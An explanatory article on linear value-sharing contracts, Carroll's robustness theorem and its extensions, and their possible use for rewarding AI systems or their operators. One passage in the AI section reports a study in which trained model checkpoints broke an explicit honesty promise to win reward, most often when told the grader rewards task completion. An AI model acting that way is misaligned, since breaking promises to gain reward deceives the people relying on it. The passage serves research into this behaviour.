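# Linear value-sharing contracts as a model for incentivizing AI agents of unknown capability

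## What is a linear value-sharing contract, and how might it apply to AI?

A linear value-sharing contract pays whoever does a piece of work a fixed fraction of the value it produces. Sharecropping leases, sales commissions and book royalties all have roughly this form. In contract theory, the branch of economics that studies how payments shape behaviour, one argument for such contracts is that a fixed share protects the payer when the payer knows only some of the things the other side can do. People who train or hire AI systems are often in that position. They have seen a system do certain things but cannot rule out that it can do others, including some that are easier for the system and less useful to the people relying on it. A fixed share might therefore also be a good way to reward an AI system, or to pay the company that runs one.

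### Hidden actions

For example, a landowner might rent a field to a farmer but live too far away to watch the work. (All figures are in thousands of dollars.) Careful work costs the farmer 25, counting effort as well as expenses, and brings in a harvest worth 140 in a good year or 60 in a bad one. Light work costs 5 and brings in 60 in a good year or 20 in a bad one. Good and bad years are equally likely, so the average harvest is 100 with careful work and 40 with light work. The landowner sees only the harvest, so if it is worth 60, they can't tell whether the farmer worked carefully in a bad year or lightly in a good one.

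On a fixed wage, the farmer will do light work, since the wage is the same either way and careful work costs 20 more. Economists call this moral hazard, which Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen (2026), in *Teaming Up with AI*, describe as the tendency to put less into someone else's project than into one's own. A large enough share of the harvest makes careful work worthwhile. With half the harvest, the farmer is left with 50 − 25 = 25 on average from careful work and 20 − 5 = 15 from light work, so the farmer will work carefully. With a quarter, careful work leaves 0 and light work leaves 5, so the farmer will do light work.

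Contract theorists call the landowner the principal, the party that wants work done and sets the payment or reward. The farmer is the agent, the party that chooses how to do the work. Carroll (2015), in *Robustness and Linear Contracts*, reduces an action to a pair (F, c), where c is the action's cost to the agent, in money or unpleasantness, and F is a probability distribution over output y, the value the work produces for the principal. This leaves out the physical details of the work, so careful farming becomes a cost of 25 and an equal chance of producing 140 or 60.

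A contract is a rule w(y) that sets the payment for each level of output y. The payment cannot depend on the agent's action, because the principal never sees it. The principal offers w, the agent picks an action, and y is drawn at random from F. The principal then keeps y − w(y), and the agent gets w(y) − c. Both parties care only about their average payoffs. Carroll assumes that an agent choosing between two equally good actions takes the one the principal prefers. A linear contract is the special case w(y) = αy, where the share α is between 0 and 1.

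The contract must also respect limited liability, which means that the agent's payment can never fall below a fixed minimum, usually zero. Without this rule, the landowner could charge a flat rent of 75 and let the farmer keep the entire harvest. The farmer would then gain the full benefit of careful work, and the landowner would collect everything that careful work is worth after its cost. But after a harvest of 60, the farmer would have to find the missing 15 elsewhere, which limited liability forbids.

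### Unknown capability

If the principal knows every action the agent can take, a fixed share is usually not the best contract. In *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists*, Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen (2026) give an example with three actions and three outcomes in which the best contract overall earns the principal 3.5 and the best linear contract earns 3. The better contract pays only for the top outcome, and computing it requires knowing every cost and probability exactly. They also warn that optimal contracts can change when those inputs change slightly, and can even pay the agent less for a better result.

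Carroll's principal knows much less. The principal knows some of the actions the agent can take, and at least one of these produces more on average than it costs. The agent may also have other actions of any kind available, and the principal has no probabilities, even rough ones, for what they might be.

"Unknown capability" here means that the principal knows some of the agent's possible actions but may not know them all. The known actions are always available, so the agent is never worse at the known job than the principal thinks, but its other options can leave the principal worse off. Suppose the farmer has heard of a crop that needs almost no tending, costs 2 to grow and brings in 70 on average. With a half share, the farmer earns 35 − 2 = 33 from this crop, more than the 25 from careful work. The farmer therefore switches, and the landowner's average income drops from 50 to 35.

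Since the principal has no probabilities for which set of actions the agent has, Carroll judges a contract by its guarantee, the lowest expected payoff the principal can get from it across every set of actions the agent might have. He proves that no contract has a better guarantee than the best linear one.

### What a share does to the agent's objective

The analogy with AI rests on one line of algebra. Write E[y] for average output. Under w(y) = αy the agent maximises

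αE[y] − c = α(E[y] − c/α).

Multiplying everything by the positive number α does not change which action comes out on top. So the agent ranks actions by E[y] − c/α, which is the value produced for the principal minus an enlarged version of the cost. At a half share the farmer chooses as if every cost were twice its real size, and at a quarter share as if it were four times. For the three ways of farming the field, E[y] − c/α comes to:

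| Action | Average output | Cost | α = 1 | α = 1/2 | α = 1/4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful work | 100 | 25 | 75 | 50 | 0 |
| Light work | 40 | 5 | 35 | 30 | 20 |
| Easy crop | 70 | 2 | 68 | 66 | 62 |

In each column, the farmer chooses the action with the highest figure. Dütting and colleagues point out that at α = 1 this is the action with the greatest total value net of cost, but the landowner then keeps nothing. Lowering the farmer's share leaves more for the landowner but pushes the farmer towards cheaper actions.

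This identity is useful because it covers actions nobody has thought of, so the principal can know how the agent will rank its options without listing them. Contracts of other shapes lack this property. Suppose the landowner instead pays a bonus of 100 for any harvest of 140 or more. Careful work is then worth 50 − 25 = 25 to the farmer, the same as under the half share. Suppose the farmer then discovers a gamble that also costs 25 and yields 140 with probability 0.6 and otherwise nothing. Its average output is only 84, but under the bonus it is worth 60 − 25 = 35 to the farmer, who takes it. Under the half share it is worth 42 − 25 = 17, so the farmer chooses careful work instead.

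The identity applies only if the payment depends on y itself, not on a proxy score, and the agent cares only about payment and cost. Both assumptions are more plausible for a farmer than for an AI system.

### From sharecropping to AI

The idea of using simple shares when information is lacking predates Carroll's theorem. Hurwicz and Shapiro (1978), in *Incentive Structures Maximizing Residual Gain under Incomplete Information*, studied a landlord who knows neither how much a sharecropper dislikes effort nor how productive the sharecropper is. Their 1977 discussion paper gives the simplest case. If the worker keeps a fraction k of output and producing y costs the worker ay², the worker produces k/(2a) and the landlord keeps k(1 − k)/(2a), which is largest at k = 1/2 whatever a is. They also showed that an even split remains best among a far wider class of schedules if the landlord maximizes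 the worst-case ratio of the actual gain to the gain possible with full information. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1987), in *Aggregation and Linearity in the Provision of Intertemporal Incentives*, derived linear pay from a different model, in which an agent acts over time and has so many possible strategies that it can exploit complicated pay schedules. They suspected that linear rules were popular because they are robust, and that no traditional model, with probabilities over everything, could show this. Carroll's paper takes up that remark. Novikov (2026), in *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory*, recounts that a Soviet school around Yu. B. Germeier had been proving theorems about guaranteed results since 1971, largely unread by Western economists. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, brought these ideas closer to AI by comparing the rewards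 used in AI training to contracts that leave things out. Since then researchers have applied contract theory to AI mostly to price AI services, but some have built linear contracts into simulations. In *Fair Contracts in Principal-Agent Games with Heterogeneous Types* (2025), a learning program plays the principal and chooses the share it offers to other learning programs.

A language model takes a prompt and assigns probabilities to possible outputs. Researchers call this mapping the model's policy, as does *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026). In reinforcement learning, the model produces many outputs, a reward function gives each one a numerical score rather than a payment, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make outputs like the high-scoring ones more probable. The score may come from an automatic check, such as whether a piece of code passes its tests. It may also come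 from a second model trained on people's judgements of which answers are better, a method known as reinforcement learning from human feedback. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) describes this method as a cycle that developers can repeat to improve the second model as well.

A fixed share of value could enter this picture in three places.

| Arrangement | Principal | Agent | Who bears the cost | Who receives the share |
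|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training reward | Developer | AI system in training | The developer pays for computing; the system faces only such costs as the reward function subtracts | Nobody, in money; the share is a score that reshapes the system |
| Promised payment | Developer or user | Trained AI system | Whoever runs the system pays for computing; the system bears only what it treats as costly | The AI system |
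| Operator payment | Client | Operator, the company that runs the AI agent | The operator | The operator |

The training reward fits the contract model least well. A developer can write a reward of the form αy − c, where c is a penalty for, say, each token (the word fragments that language models read and write), and the identity then describes what the training favours. But the developer has chosen both terms. A farmer already dislikes effort, whereas, as Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield observe, the designer sets an AI system's goal, at least in principle. The developer also gives up nothing by raising the share. The formal model in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) reflects this by making the principal's value depend on the behaviour that the rewards bring about, without deducting the rewards themselves.

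Whether a system in training "receives" reward in any sense that matters to it is disputed. Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that reward is a tool for altering a network, and that a system trained to put away trash will most likely end up caring about trash rather than reward. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, report evidence that makes this harder to rely on. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different stages of a training run without safety training, and further trained copies of each on invented documents about what the grader (the process that scores outputs) rewards. They then set a task that a copy could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest. A late-stage copy broke the promise 87% of the time if its documents described a grader that rewards finishing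 the task, and 9% of the time if they described one that rewards honesty. For an early-stage copy, the figures were 40% and 24%. Turner never denied that reward can become a system's target, only that it generally does, and a single run cannot settle how common this is. But the results make it plausible that some trained systems act to get the reward.

A linear contract could be offered to an AI system after training by promising it, say, a tenth of what a task earns if it does the task. The promise works as an incentive only if the system's policy can respond to it. Economists normally assume that agents respond to incentives, but *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) treats this as something to measure for each system. The experiments that *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) reviews show that language models change their behaviour with the contract on offer, but also with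 social framing, which one would not expect of an agent that simply weighs payment against cost. It is also unclear what the agent's cost, c, would be, since the system does not pay for the electricity it uses.

The operator does pay for the computing, so paying the operator is the closest match to the farmer and the field. *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (2026) treats each action as a choice of which AI model to run on the client's task, with the computing it needs as the cost. *Contracting for LLM Delegation* (Sreenivas and Larson, 2026) adds a second hidden choice, the number of tokens to spend. The client pays the operator a share α of the quality of the result, which is all the client can see. Most clients today pay per token or by subscription instead. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen note that per-token prices can encourage long-winded work, while subscriptions can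 encourage operators to spend little on the work.

Paying the operator of an AI system is different from paying the system itself, though the two are easily confused. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen acknowledge that the view of AI agents as money-maximisers comes partly from conflating them with their providers. They still find it a useful model, because companies may build their own trade-offs into the systems they sell. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) treats the language model as the agent, and contrasts this with earlier work in which the agent is the service provider. A client who pays the operator a larger share may get a stronger model or a longer run, because the operator decides both, but the AI system's behaviour during that run still depends on its training.

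## Why does a fixed share protect a principal who does not know what the agent can do?

When the farmer on a half share switched to the easy crop, the landowner's average income fell from 50 to 35. An even easier crop could lower it further, but as long as careful work remains possible, the landowner will average at least 25, whatever the farmer discovers. Careful work leaves the farmer with an average of 25 after costs, so the farmer will switch only to something that leaves at least that much. On a half share, the landowner collects the same amount as the farmer and pays no farming costs.

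To keep the numbers simple, suppose the principal knows of only one action, in which the agent produces output worth exactly 100 at a cost of 4. A surprise is any action the principal does not know about. It can have any nonnegative cost and any distribution of nonnegative output.

### From the agent's payoff to the principal's

Write U₀ for the most the agent can earn, after costs, from its known actions. The principal offers a share α, and the agent looks over everything it can do and picks some action with average output E[y] and cost c. Carroll derives the guarantee from two inequalities and an identity:

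αE[y] ≥ αE[y] − c, because costs are never negative.

αE[y] − c ≥ U₀, because the known actions are still there, and the agent would not pick anything worse.

(1 − α)E[y] = ((1 − α)/α) × αE[y], because the two parties are splitting the same output.

Together these give

(1 − α)E[y] ≥ ((1 − α)/α) × U₀.

The left side is what the principal keeps on average. The second inequality holds whatever else the agent can do, because extra available actions can raise the agent's payoff but never lower it. The identity then converts the agent's minimum payoff into a minimum for the principal.

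With a 20% share, the known action pays the agent 20 and costs it 4, so the agent's net payoff is U₀ = 16. The principal keeps four times what the agent receives, and therefore gets at least 4 × 16 = 64.

The principal needs to know only that the agent has some action worth at least a certain amount to it, not what that action is. In *A General Framework for Robust Contracting Models*, Walton and Carroll (2022) give the example of an agent that receives a quarter of the value it produces and has some action worth at least 1,500 to it. The agent will choose an action that pays it at least 1,500, and the principal keeps three times what the agent is paid, so the principal can count on at least 4,500. Carroll notes that the economist Sylvain Chassang published the same calculation in 2013.

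### The worst surprise

A 20% share cannot guarantee the principal more than 64. Suppose the agent turns out to have a free action that yields 80.1 for certain. Its share would be 16.02, slightly more than the 16 it keeps from the known action, so it takes the free action and the principal gets 64.08 instead of 80. As the free action's yield falls towards 80, the principal's payoff falls towards 64. At exactly 80 the agent is indifferent, and would break the tie in the principal's favour by staying with the known action. *Randomization and the Robustness of Linear Contracts* (Kambhampati, Peng and colleagues, 2025) breaks ties against the principal instead, and finds that the guarantee of every positive share stays the same.

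An unexpected action does less damage if it costs the agent something. The agent will take an action that costs it 2 only if the action pays it at least 18. The action must then yield at least 90, which leaves the principal at least 72. A free action that yields only 70 does no damage, because it would pay the agent 14, less than the 16 it can already earn, and the agent would ignore it.

Under a linear contract, an unknown action can benefit the agent and still hurt the principal, so Novikov's summary of Carroll's result, that any unknown action that benefits the agent also benefits the principal, is too strong. For example, a free action that yields 81 raises the agent's payoff from 16 to 16.2 but cuts the principal's from 80 to 64.8. The share links the principal's income to the agent's payment before costs, so the agent can gain by saving on cost even when its payment and the principal's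 income both fall. The principal's loss is limited because the known action costs only 4. The agent can save at most 4 by abandoning that action, so it will accept at most 4 less in payment. The principal receives four times the agent's payment and therefore loses at most 16.

### Choosing the share

An agent on a share α ranks its actions by E[y] − c/α. At 20%, the known action scores 100 − 4/0.2 = 80. Any action the agent prefers must score at least 80, and since cost can only lower a score, that action must produce at least 80 on average. The principal keeps a fraction 1 − α of this, so the guarantee is

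(1 − α)(E[y] − c/α),

where E[y] and c now belong to the known action. For the action that yields 100 at a cost of 4:

| Share | Agent's payoff from the known action | Lowest average output the agent could choose | Principal's payoff with no surprise | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 0 | 0 | 96 | 0 |
| 10% | 6 | 60 | 90 | 54 |
| 20% | 16 | 80 | 80 | 64 |
| 40% | 36 | 90 | 60 | 54 |
| 50% | 46 | 92 | 50 | 46 |

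A larger share costs the principal more but makes the agent less willing to give up output in order to save effort. To find the best balance, multiply out the guarantee:

E[y] + c − αE[y] − c/α.

The share appears only in the last two terms. Their product is cE[y] whatever α is, and two positive numbers with a fixed product have the smallest sum when they are equal. So the best share satisfies αE[y] = c/α, which gives

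α = √(c/E[y]).

Each of the two terms then equals √(cE[y]), and the guarantee becomes

E[y] + c − 2√(cE[y]) = (√E[y] − √c)².

With an output of 100 and a cost of 4, the share is √0.04 = 20% and the guarantee is (10 − 2)² = 64.

If the principal knows several actions, Carroll's rule is to find the one with the largest √E[y] − √c and set the share for that action. For the farmer, careful work gives √100 − √25 = 5 and light work gives √40 − √5, or about 4.1. The landowner should therefore set the share for careful work, which is √(25/100), so the half share is the best one. It guarantees the landowner 5² = 25. If a known action costs nothing, the formula can give a share of zero, since an agent that breaks ties in the principal's favour will take that action without pay. In *Robust Incentives for Effort*, Carroll illustrates the guarantee with a known action that yields 90 at a cost of 10. A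 share of one-third, which the formula also gives, secures the principal 40.

The rule needs only the average output and cost of each known action, not how output varies around its average or any estimate of how likely surprises are. But the guarantee can be poor when the known action is barely worth doing. The principal is guaranteed a fraction (√E[y] − √c)/(√E[y] + √c) of the surplus E[y] − c. For an output of 100, that is two-thirds of the surplus at a cost of 4 and one-third at a cost of 25. At a cost of 81, the best contract gives the agent 90% of the output and guarantees the principal only 1 out of a surplus of 19.

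The protection also reduces what the principal keeps if the agent turns out to have only the known action. A principal who was certain of this could offer a 4% share, just enough to cover the agent's cost, and keep 96 instead of the 80 left by a 20% share. But the 4% share guarantees the principal nothing, because it gives the agent a payoff of zero from the known action, so the agent would prefer any free action that produces a little output. Carroll warns economists not to cite the theorem when they assume linear contracts in models where the principal knows everything, since the best share in such a model is usually different.

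Few real principals plan only for the worst case. Carroll (2018), in *Robustness in Mechanism Design and Contracting*, suggests that the worst-case criterion can also be read less literally, as a precise way to say that a linear contract secures something for the principal even when the principal knows very little. On that reading, the 64 is a property of the contract that might appeal even to people who have never tried to maximise it.

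### A pass mark for comparison

A bonus for reaching a target is a familiar alternative to a fixed share. Suppose the principal pays 20 for any output of 50 or more, and nothing below that. The known action still earns the agent 20, or 16 after costs, and the principal still keeps 80. If the agent has no actions unknown to the principal, both sides get the same payoffs as under the 20% share.

The agent may also have a free action that yields 50 with probability 0.8 and nothing otherwise. This action would pay the agent 0.8 × 20 = 16 on average, the same as the known action, so a slightly higher chance of success would make the agent switch. The principal would then get about 0.8 × (50 − 20) = 24 on average. Under the 20% share, the same gamble would pay the agent only 8 on average, so the agent would not take it.

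The pass mark pays 20% of an output of 100 but 40% of an output of 50. The agent only has to find an action that produces an output for which the payment is the largest share. Walton and Carroll describe this as a general weakness of nonlinear contracts. If the agent might have many possible actions, any bend in the payment schedule gives it something to exploit. The principal has to assume that, among output distributions with the same average, the agent will find the one that pays it the most. Under a linear contract, all of these distributions give the agent the same average pay.

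### Why no other contract does better

Many other schedules also guarantee the principal something, but Carroll proved that none guarantees more than the best linear contract. His theorem covers any one schedule of nonnegative payments, including schedules that jump, like the pass mark, or pay less for better results. Letting the agent choose from a menu of schedules does not raise the guarantee. Choosing the schedule at random can raise it, but Kambhampati and colleagues show that the schedules in the draw should still be linear.

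The main proof converts any contract into a linear one without lowering its guarantee. Carroll illustrates it by plotting the contract as a curve, with output on the horizontal axis and payment on the vertical. For the pass-mark contract, the curve is at zero until output reaches 50, then jumps to 20 and stays there.

Each action is a point in this drawing, with its average output as one coordinate and its average payment as the other. An action with a guaranteed result lies on the curve. A gamble lies between the points for its possible results, so actions can fill the whole area inside a rubber band stretched around the curve. For the pass mark, the left edge of this area is a straight line from the origin to (50, 20).

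The agent will not accept a payoff below 16, so the principal can ignore points below the horizontal line at height 16. The principal's payoff at a point is its horizontal coordinate minus its vertical one, and gets worse towards the left. The worst point is therefore where the line meets the left edge of the band. For the pass mark, this is (40, 16), a gamble that produces 50 with probability 0.8, and it gives the principal 40 − 16 = 24. If a contract has a positive guarantee, the worst point cannot lie higher up the edge. If it did, the agent would still accept a surprise with a slightly larger chance of producing nothing, and the principal would be worse off.

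The next step is to draw a straight line, called a support line, through the worst point so that the entire banded area lies on it or to its right. For the pass mark, this line runs along the band's left edge and has the equation w′(y) = 0.4y. The principal then offers the line as a contract in place of the old one.

The new contract never pays less than the old one, because the curve never rises above the line. Paying more improves the principal's guarantee because it raises the minimum the agent will accept. With 40% of output, the known action leaves the agent 40 − 4 = 36 instead of 16. The principal keeps 1.5 times what the agent receives, so the guarantee rises from 24 to 54. If the agent takes the known action, the principal is worse off, with 60 instead of 80. Lowering the share from 40% to 20% then raises the guarantee to 64.

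The support line can start above the origin. Suppose the principal pays 10 whatever happens and another 10 for any output of 50 or more. The known action again pays 20, and the agent's minimum is again 16. The worst surprise is now a free action that yields 50 with probability 0.6. On average, it pays the agent 10 + 6 = 16 and produces 30, so the principal gets 14. The support line is w′(y) = 10 + 0.2y. If the principal uses this line as the contract, the agent nets 26 from the known action. The worst surprise is then a free action that yields 80, for which the principal pays 26 and keeps 54. The principal can also drop the constant of 10 without changing the agent's choices, because the agent received it whatever it did. This leaves a 20% share and raises the principal's guarantee to 64.

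In symbols, Carroll shows that for any contract w worth considering there are numbers κ and λ, with λ positive, such that

y − w(y) ≥ κ + λw(y) for every output y,

and the guarantee is exactly κ + λU₀. (Here U₀ is the agent's best payoff from known actions under the contract w.) The inequality says that what the principal keeps is never less than a fixed amount plus a fixed multiple of what the agent receives. For the pass mark, κ is 0 and λ is 1.5. The principal keeps exactly 1.5 times the payment when output is 50, and four times the payment when output is 100. That surplus at 100 adds nothing to the guarantee, since the worst surprise avoids it. Replacing the inequality with an equality and solving for the payment gives the support line, w′(y) = (y − κ)/(1 + λ).

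Kambhampati and colleagues reach the same line without a drawing. They imagine an opponent who designs a surprise to leave the principal with as little as possible, subject to the agent being willing to take it. The opponent's problem is a linear program, meaning that it minimises a weighted sum subject to constraints that are also weighted sums. Every linear program has a companion problem, called its dual. Here the dual is to choose κ and λ to make κ + λU₀ as large as possible while the inequality above still holds. By a standard theorem, the two problems have the same optimal value, so the best straight-line bound equals the guarantee.

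Carroll also gives a shorter proof, which the economist Lucas Maestri suggested. It compares any contract with a linear share that pays the same fraction of average output for the known action the agent would choose. For the pass mark at 50, that fraction is 20/100, so the comparison is with a 20% share. Suppose a surprise hurts the principal under the share, such as the free action that yields 80. We can then construct a surprise for the old contract that reproduces the known action's output with probability 80/100 and otherwise yields nothing, at the same cost as the original surprise. Under the pass mark, this gamble pays the agent 16 and leaves the principal 64, just as the free 80 does under the share. In general, the constructed surprise is at least as attractive to the agent as the original one was, and leaves the principal no better off. So for every surprise that hurts the principal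 under the share, there is one at least as bad under the old contract. Dütting and colleagues describe the theorem's proof in much the same way, as finding, for each nonlinear contract, a set of actions under which it earns no more than some linear contract guarantees. This proof goes directly from the pass mark to the 20% share, without going through 40%. Carroll nevertheless prefers the support-line proof, partly because it also shows when the best contract has to be linear.

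### When other contracts tie

The theorem allows for nonlinear contracts that do equally well. If the pass mark moves from 50 to 100, the principal pays 20 for any output of 100 or more. The payment never exceeds 20% of output, so the principal always keeps at least four times what the agent receives. The known action still leaves the agent 16, so the guarantee is 4 × 16 = 64, the same as for the best share. The same guarantee holds for any contract whose payment curve touches the 20% line at 100 and never rises above it, even one that pays 20 for an output of exactly 100 and nothing for any other output. The earlier contract therefore did badly because its pass mark of 50 was too low.

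These ties rely on the principal knowing exactly what the known action will produce. Suppose it yields 90 or 110 with equal probability, with the same average and cost as before. The 20% share still guarantees the principal 64. The pass mark at 100 now pays out only half the time, so the known action gives the agent 10 − 4 = 6 on average. A free action that yields 100 with probability 0.3 gives the agent the same 6, and the principal's guarantee falls to 0.3 × 80 = 24. A principal who knew the two possible outputs could restore the tie by paying 18 for 90, 22 for 110 and nothing for anything else. But that contract equals the 20% share at both outputs, and it would also have to equal it at any further output the known action might produce.

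Under Carroll's full-support condition, every contract with the best guarantee is linear. The condition requires that every known action, except doing nothing at no cost, could produce any output in the possible range. (For a continuous range, this means that each interval of outputs has some probability, however small.) A nonlinear contract's curve falls below its support line somewhere, and the known action has some chance of producing an output there, so replacing the curve with the line strictly raises the agent's minimum payoff. The principal's guarantee rises by at least λ times as much. For the pass mark at 50, the agent's minimum rose by 20 and λ was 1.5, so the guarantee rose by 30, from 24 to 54. If the contract was already a straight line but included a constant, dropping the constant also strictly improves the guarantee.

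*Simple Incentives and Diverse Beliefs* (Rosenthal, 2025) states the underlying geometric fact that, under full support, an action's point lies strictly inside the banded area unless the contract is a straight line. With the pass mark at 100 and a known action that always yields 100, the point was on the edge, at (100, 20). Once the output could be 90 or 110, the point dropped to (100, 10), inside the band.

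Full support makes the best contract linear but does not always determine which share is best. Suppose the principal also knows an action that yields 81 on average at a cost of 1. Since √81 − √1 and √100 − √4 are both 8, a share of one-ninth and a share of one-fifth both guarantee the principal 64. Carroll calls this a knife-edge case, since any small change in the numbers breaks the tie. The principal still has a reason to offer the larger share. If the agent can take only the actions the principal knows, it produces 100 on average when offered one-fifth, and the principal keeps 80. When offered one-ninth, it produces 81 on average, and the principal keeps 72.

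## Which changes to the assumptions keep the fixed share best?

Carroll's theorem depends mainly on the assumptions that the agent might have almost any unexpected action available and that its payment cannot fall below a fixed floor. If either assumption is dropped, another contract can beat the fixed share. Most of the other assumptions matter less, although changing them often changes which share is best. In the examples below, the known action again yields exactly 100 at a cost of 4, so the best share is 20% and the guarantee is 64.

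### How varied the surprises must be

A fixed share is still best when the agent can have at most one action beyond the known ones. Carroll finds that this limit leaves every guarantee unchanged, because the agent takes only one action in the end. But the extra action must be allowed to have any cost and any distribution of output. The theorem can fail if the principal is sure that every unknown action is close to a known one.

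Suppose the agent can always do nothing, and any action unknown to the principal costs at least 3 and yields between 95 and 105. The best fixed share is then 4%, just enough to cover the cost of the known action. The worst unknown action yields 95 at a cost of 3, which leaves the principal 91.2. The principal would do better to pay 4 for any output of 100 or more and nothing otherwise. The agent would then take an unknown action only if it reached 100 at least three-quarters of the time, so the principal would be guaranteed at least 95.75. If unknown actions could have any cost and output, this contract would guarantee the principal nothing, because the agent would switch to any costless action with a small chance of reaching 100.

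The principal can even be unsure about the known actions. It might know that the agent can do one of two jobs, but not which. Carroll's proof still works, provided that in either case the agent could also have any action the principal doesn't know about.

Walton and Carroll state the requirement in terms of how the agent might respond to a contract. Under a condition they call Richness, if the agent might produce some distribution of output, it might also produce any other distribution with the same average that pays it at least as much. They show that Richness is not enough by itself, and that the agent's behaviour must also satisfy Responsiveness. This means that if the agent would not do something under the old contract, it must still not do it under a new one that pays no more for it and at least as much for everything the agent might have done under the old one.

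A single agent that weighs payment against cost always behaves this way, but an organisation might not. Walton and Carroll consider a principal who pays a supervisor, who then writes a contract with the agent. A fixed share is best for the principal if the supervisor knows everything the agent can do, or if the supervisor may know more than the principal but still plans for the worst case. It may not be best if the supervisor knows only what the principal knows and plans for the worst case.

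### A floor on payment

Without a floor on payments, the principal could sell the project to the agent for a fixed price, like a landowner who charges a flat rent. If the price equals the known surplus, the contract is w(y) = y − 96. The agent would lose 16 by taking the free action that yields 80, which is the worst case for the principal under a 20% share. The principal would collect 96 whatever happened, and no contract the agent is willing to accept can guarantee more, since the agent may have only the known action.

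A fixed share can still be best when the floor is not zero. If the agent can put down a deposit of 16, the best contract is a 20% share minus the deposit, which raises the guarantee from 64 to 80.

An agent with a good offer elsewhere may demand a higher payoff. Suppose a 20% share gives it 16 after costs, but it insists on 26. The principal could add a fixed fee of 10, but this would lower the principal's guaranteed payoff to 54. Raising the share to 30% would also give the agent 26, and would guarantee the principal about 60.7. Carroll proves that whenever the agent needs a minimum payoff, a larger share is better for the principal than a fee, because it also makes the agent care more about output.

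### Limits on cost and other things the principal can see

In the basic model, the worst-case unknown actions produce a lot of output at no cost to the agent, which is often implausible. Carroll therefore considers a version in which the principal knows a lower bound on the cost of producing any given average output. A linear contract is still best as long as this bound is convex, meaning that its slope never decreases as output grows.

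If the principal knows that every 100 units of output must cost the agent at least 2, the best share falls from 20% to 16%, and the principal's guarantee rises from 64 to 72. At 16%, the known action leaves the agent 12. The worst unknown action produces about 85.7 at a cost of about 1.7, which also leaves the agent 12. The principal keeps 84% of that output, or 72.

The principal may also see things other than output that say something about cost, such as hours worked or materials used. Carroll shows that the best contract is then affine in everything observed:

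w = α₁z₁ + α₂z₂ + … + αₖzₖ + β,

where z₁ is output, the other z's are the other observations, and β is a constant. The contract is still a weighted sum, but no longer a fixed share of output.

If the principal knows that steady results cost more to produce than erratic ones with the same average, the best contract is quadratic in output, y, rather than linear. The bound on cost then depends on the average of y² as well as the average of y, and Carroll treats y² as a second observation.

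### Drawing the share at random

A principal who offers one share can guarantee more by drawing the share at random and showing the agent the result. Suppose the principal tosses a coin between 10% and 20%, which guarantee 54 and 64 on their own. The worst surprise against 20% is a free action that yields 80. The agent would also take this action at 10%, but the principal would then keep 72, so the average over the coin toss is (64 + 72)/2 = 68. The worst surprise against 10% is a free action that yields 60. The agent would ignore it at 20%, leaving the principal with 80, so the average is (54 + 80)/2 = 67. No surprise or combination of surprises lowers the average further, so the coin toss guarantees 67, more than either share alone.

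Kambhampati and colleagues find the best way to draw the share. Let U₀(α) be the agent's best payoff from known actions at share α, and let α* be the share that maximises

U₀(α) / (−ln(1 − α)).

The maximum value of this expression is the principal's guarantee. If α* is above zero, the principal draws a share between 0 and α*, and the probability that it is α or less is

G(α) = ln(1 − α) / ln(1 − α*).

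For the known action, α* is about 27% and the guarantee is about 73. The draw exceeds 20% about 29% of the time. About 13% of the time it is below 4%, too little to cover the known action's cost.

The gain from randomizing is largest when the known action is barely worth doing. If it costs 81 instead of 4, the best single share guarantees 1, while the best random draw guarantees about 4.7. The ratio of the second guarantee to the first grows without limit as the cost approaches the output.

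Randomizing the contract can benefit the agent as well as the principal. Kambhampati and colleagues give an example with two known actions, one that yields 4 at a cost of 1 and another that yields 1.25 at no cost. The best single contract pays the agent essentially nothing and guarantees the principal 1.25. The best random draw offers the agent shares of up to about 62% and guarantees the principal 1.53.

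The contracts in the lottery should still be linear, because Kambhampati and colleagues show that the principal can replace the contracts in any finite lottery with linear ones, one at a time and with the same probabilities, without lowering the guarantee. The lottery helps only if the agent's possible actions are fixed before the draw. If the worst-case actions can depend on the share drawn, the principal can do no better than offer the best single share.

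### Known averages, unknown variation

A fixed share can also be best when the principal knows everything the agent can do and the average output of each action, but not how much the output varies. The principal then judges a contract by how it performs under the worst distributions with those averages. Dütting, Roughgarden and Talgam-Cohen proved this in 2019 for a single measure of output. *Distributional Robustness of Linear Contracts* (Zuo, 2026) gives a shorter argument and extends the result to settings with several tasks.

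Suppose output can be anything from 0 to 200, and the principal pays 20 whenever output is at least 50. An action with any average output in this range could be a gamble whose only results are 0 and 200. If all the agent's actions are such gambles, this pass-mark contract pays exactly 10% of each action's average output. A 10% share would pay the same for every action, so the agent would make the same choice and the principal would earn the same amount. With the share, the principal would also earn this amount under any other distributions with the same averages, because the average payment depends only on average output. The pass-mark contract might do worse under other distributions, so its worst case cannot be better than the share's.

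The principal in this model has no unknown actions to guard against, so the best share is often lower than in Carroll's model. If the farmer can do only careful or light work, a one-third share is just enough to make careful work the better choice. The landowner then keeps two-thirds of the harvest instead of half.

With several tasks, the contract pays a separate rate for each task's result. For some special cases, Zuo also calculates how much the principal gives up by using a linear contract. If the benefit grows with the square root of effort and the cost with its square, the best linear contract earns the principal about 79% of the surplus the principal would get by dictating effort and paying only its cost.

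### Several agents

In a team, agents can gain at one another's expense as well as at the principal's. *Robust Incentives for Teams* (Dai and Toikka, 2022) studies a principal who knows only some of the actions each team member can take, while the members know all of each other's possible actions.

The working paper of the same title, by Dai and Toikka (2017), illustrates the problem with a tournament in which the more productive of two workers wins a bonus. Each worker may have a trick that takes no effort, such as claiming credit for the other's work, and that wins the bonus against an honest colleague. The only equilibrium (a pair of choices that neither worker gains by changing alone) is for both to use their tricks. Nothing then gets produced, but the principal still pays the bonus.

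To rule this out, the members' payments must rise and fall in fixed proportion to one another. Dai and Toikka prove that a linear contract gives an outside owner the best profit guarantee. If there is no outside owner and the team must divide exactly what it produces, profit-sharing works best.

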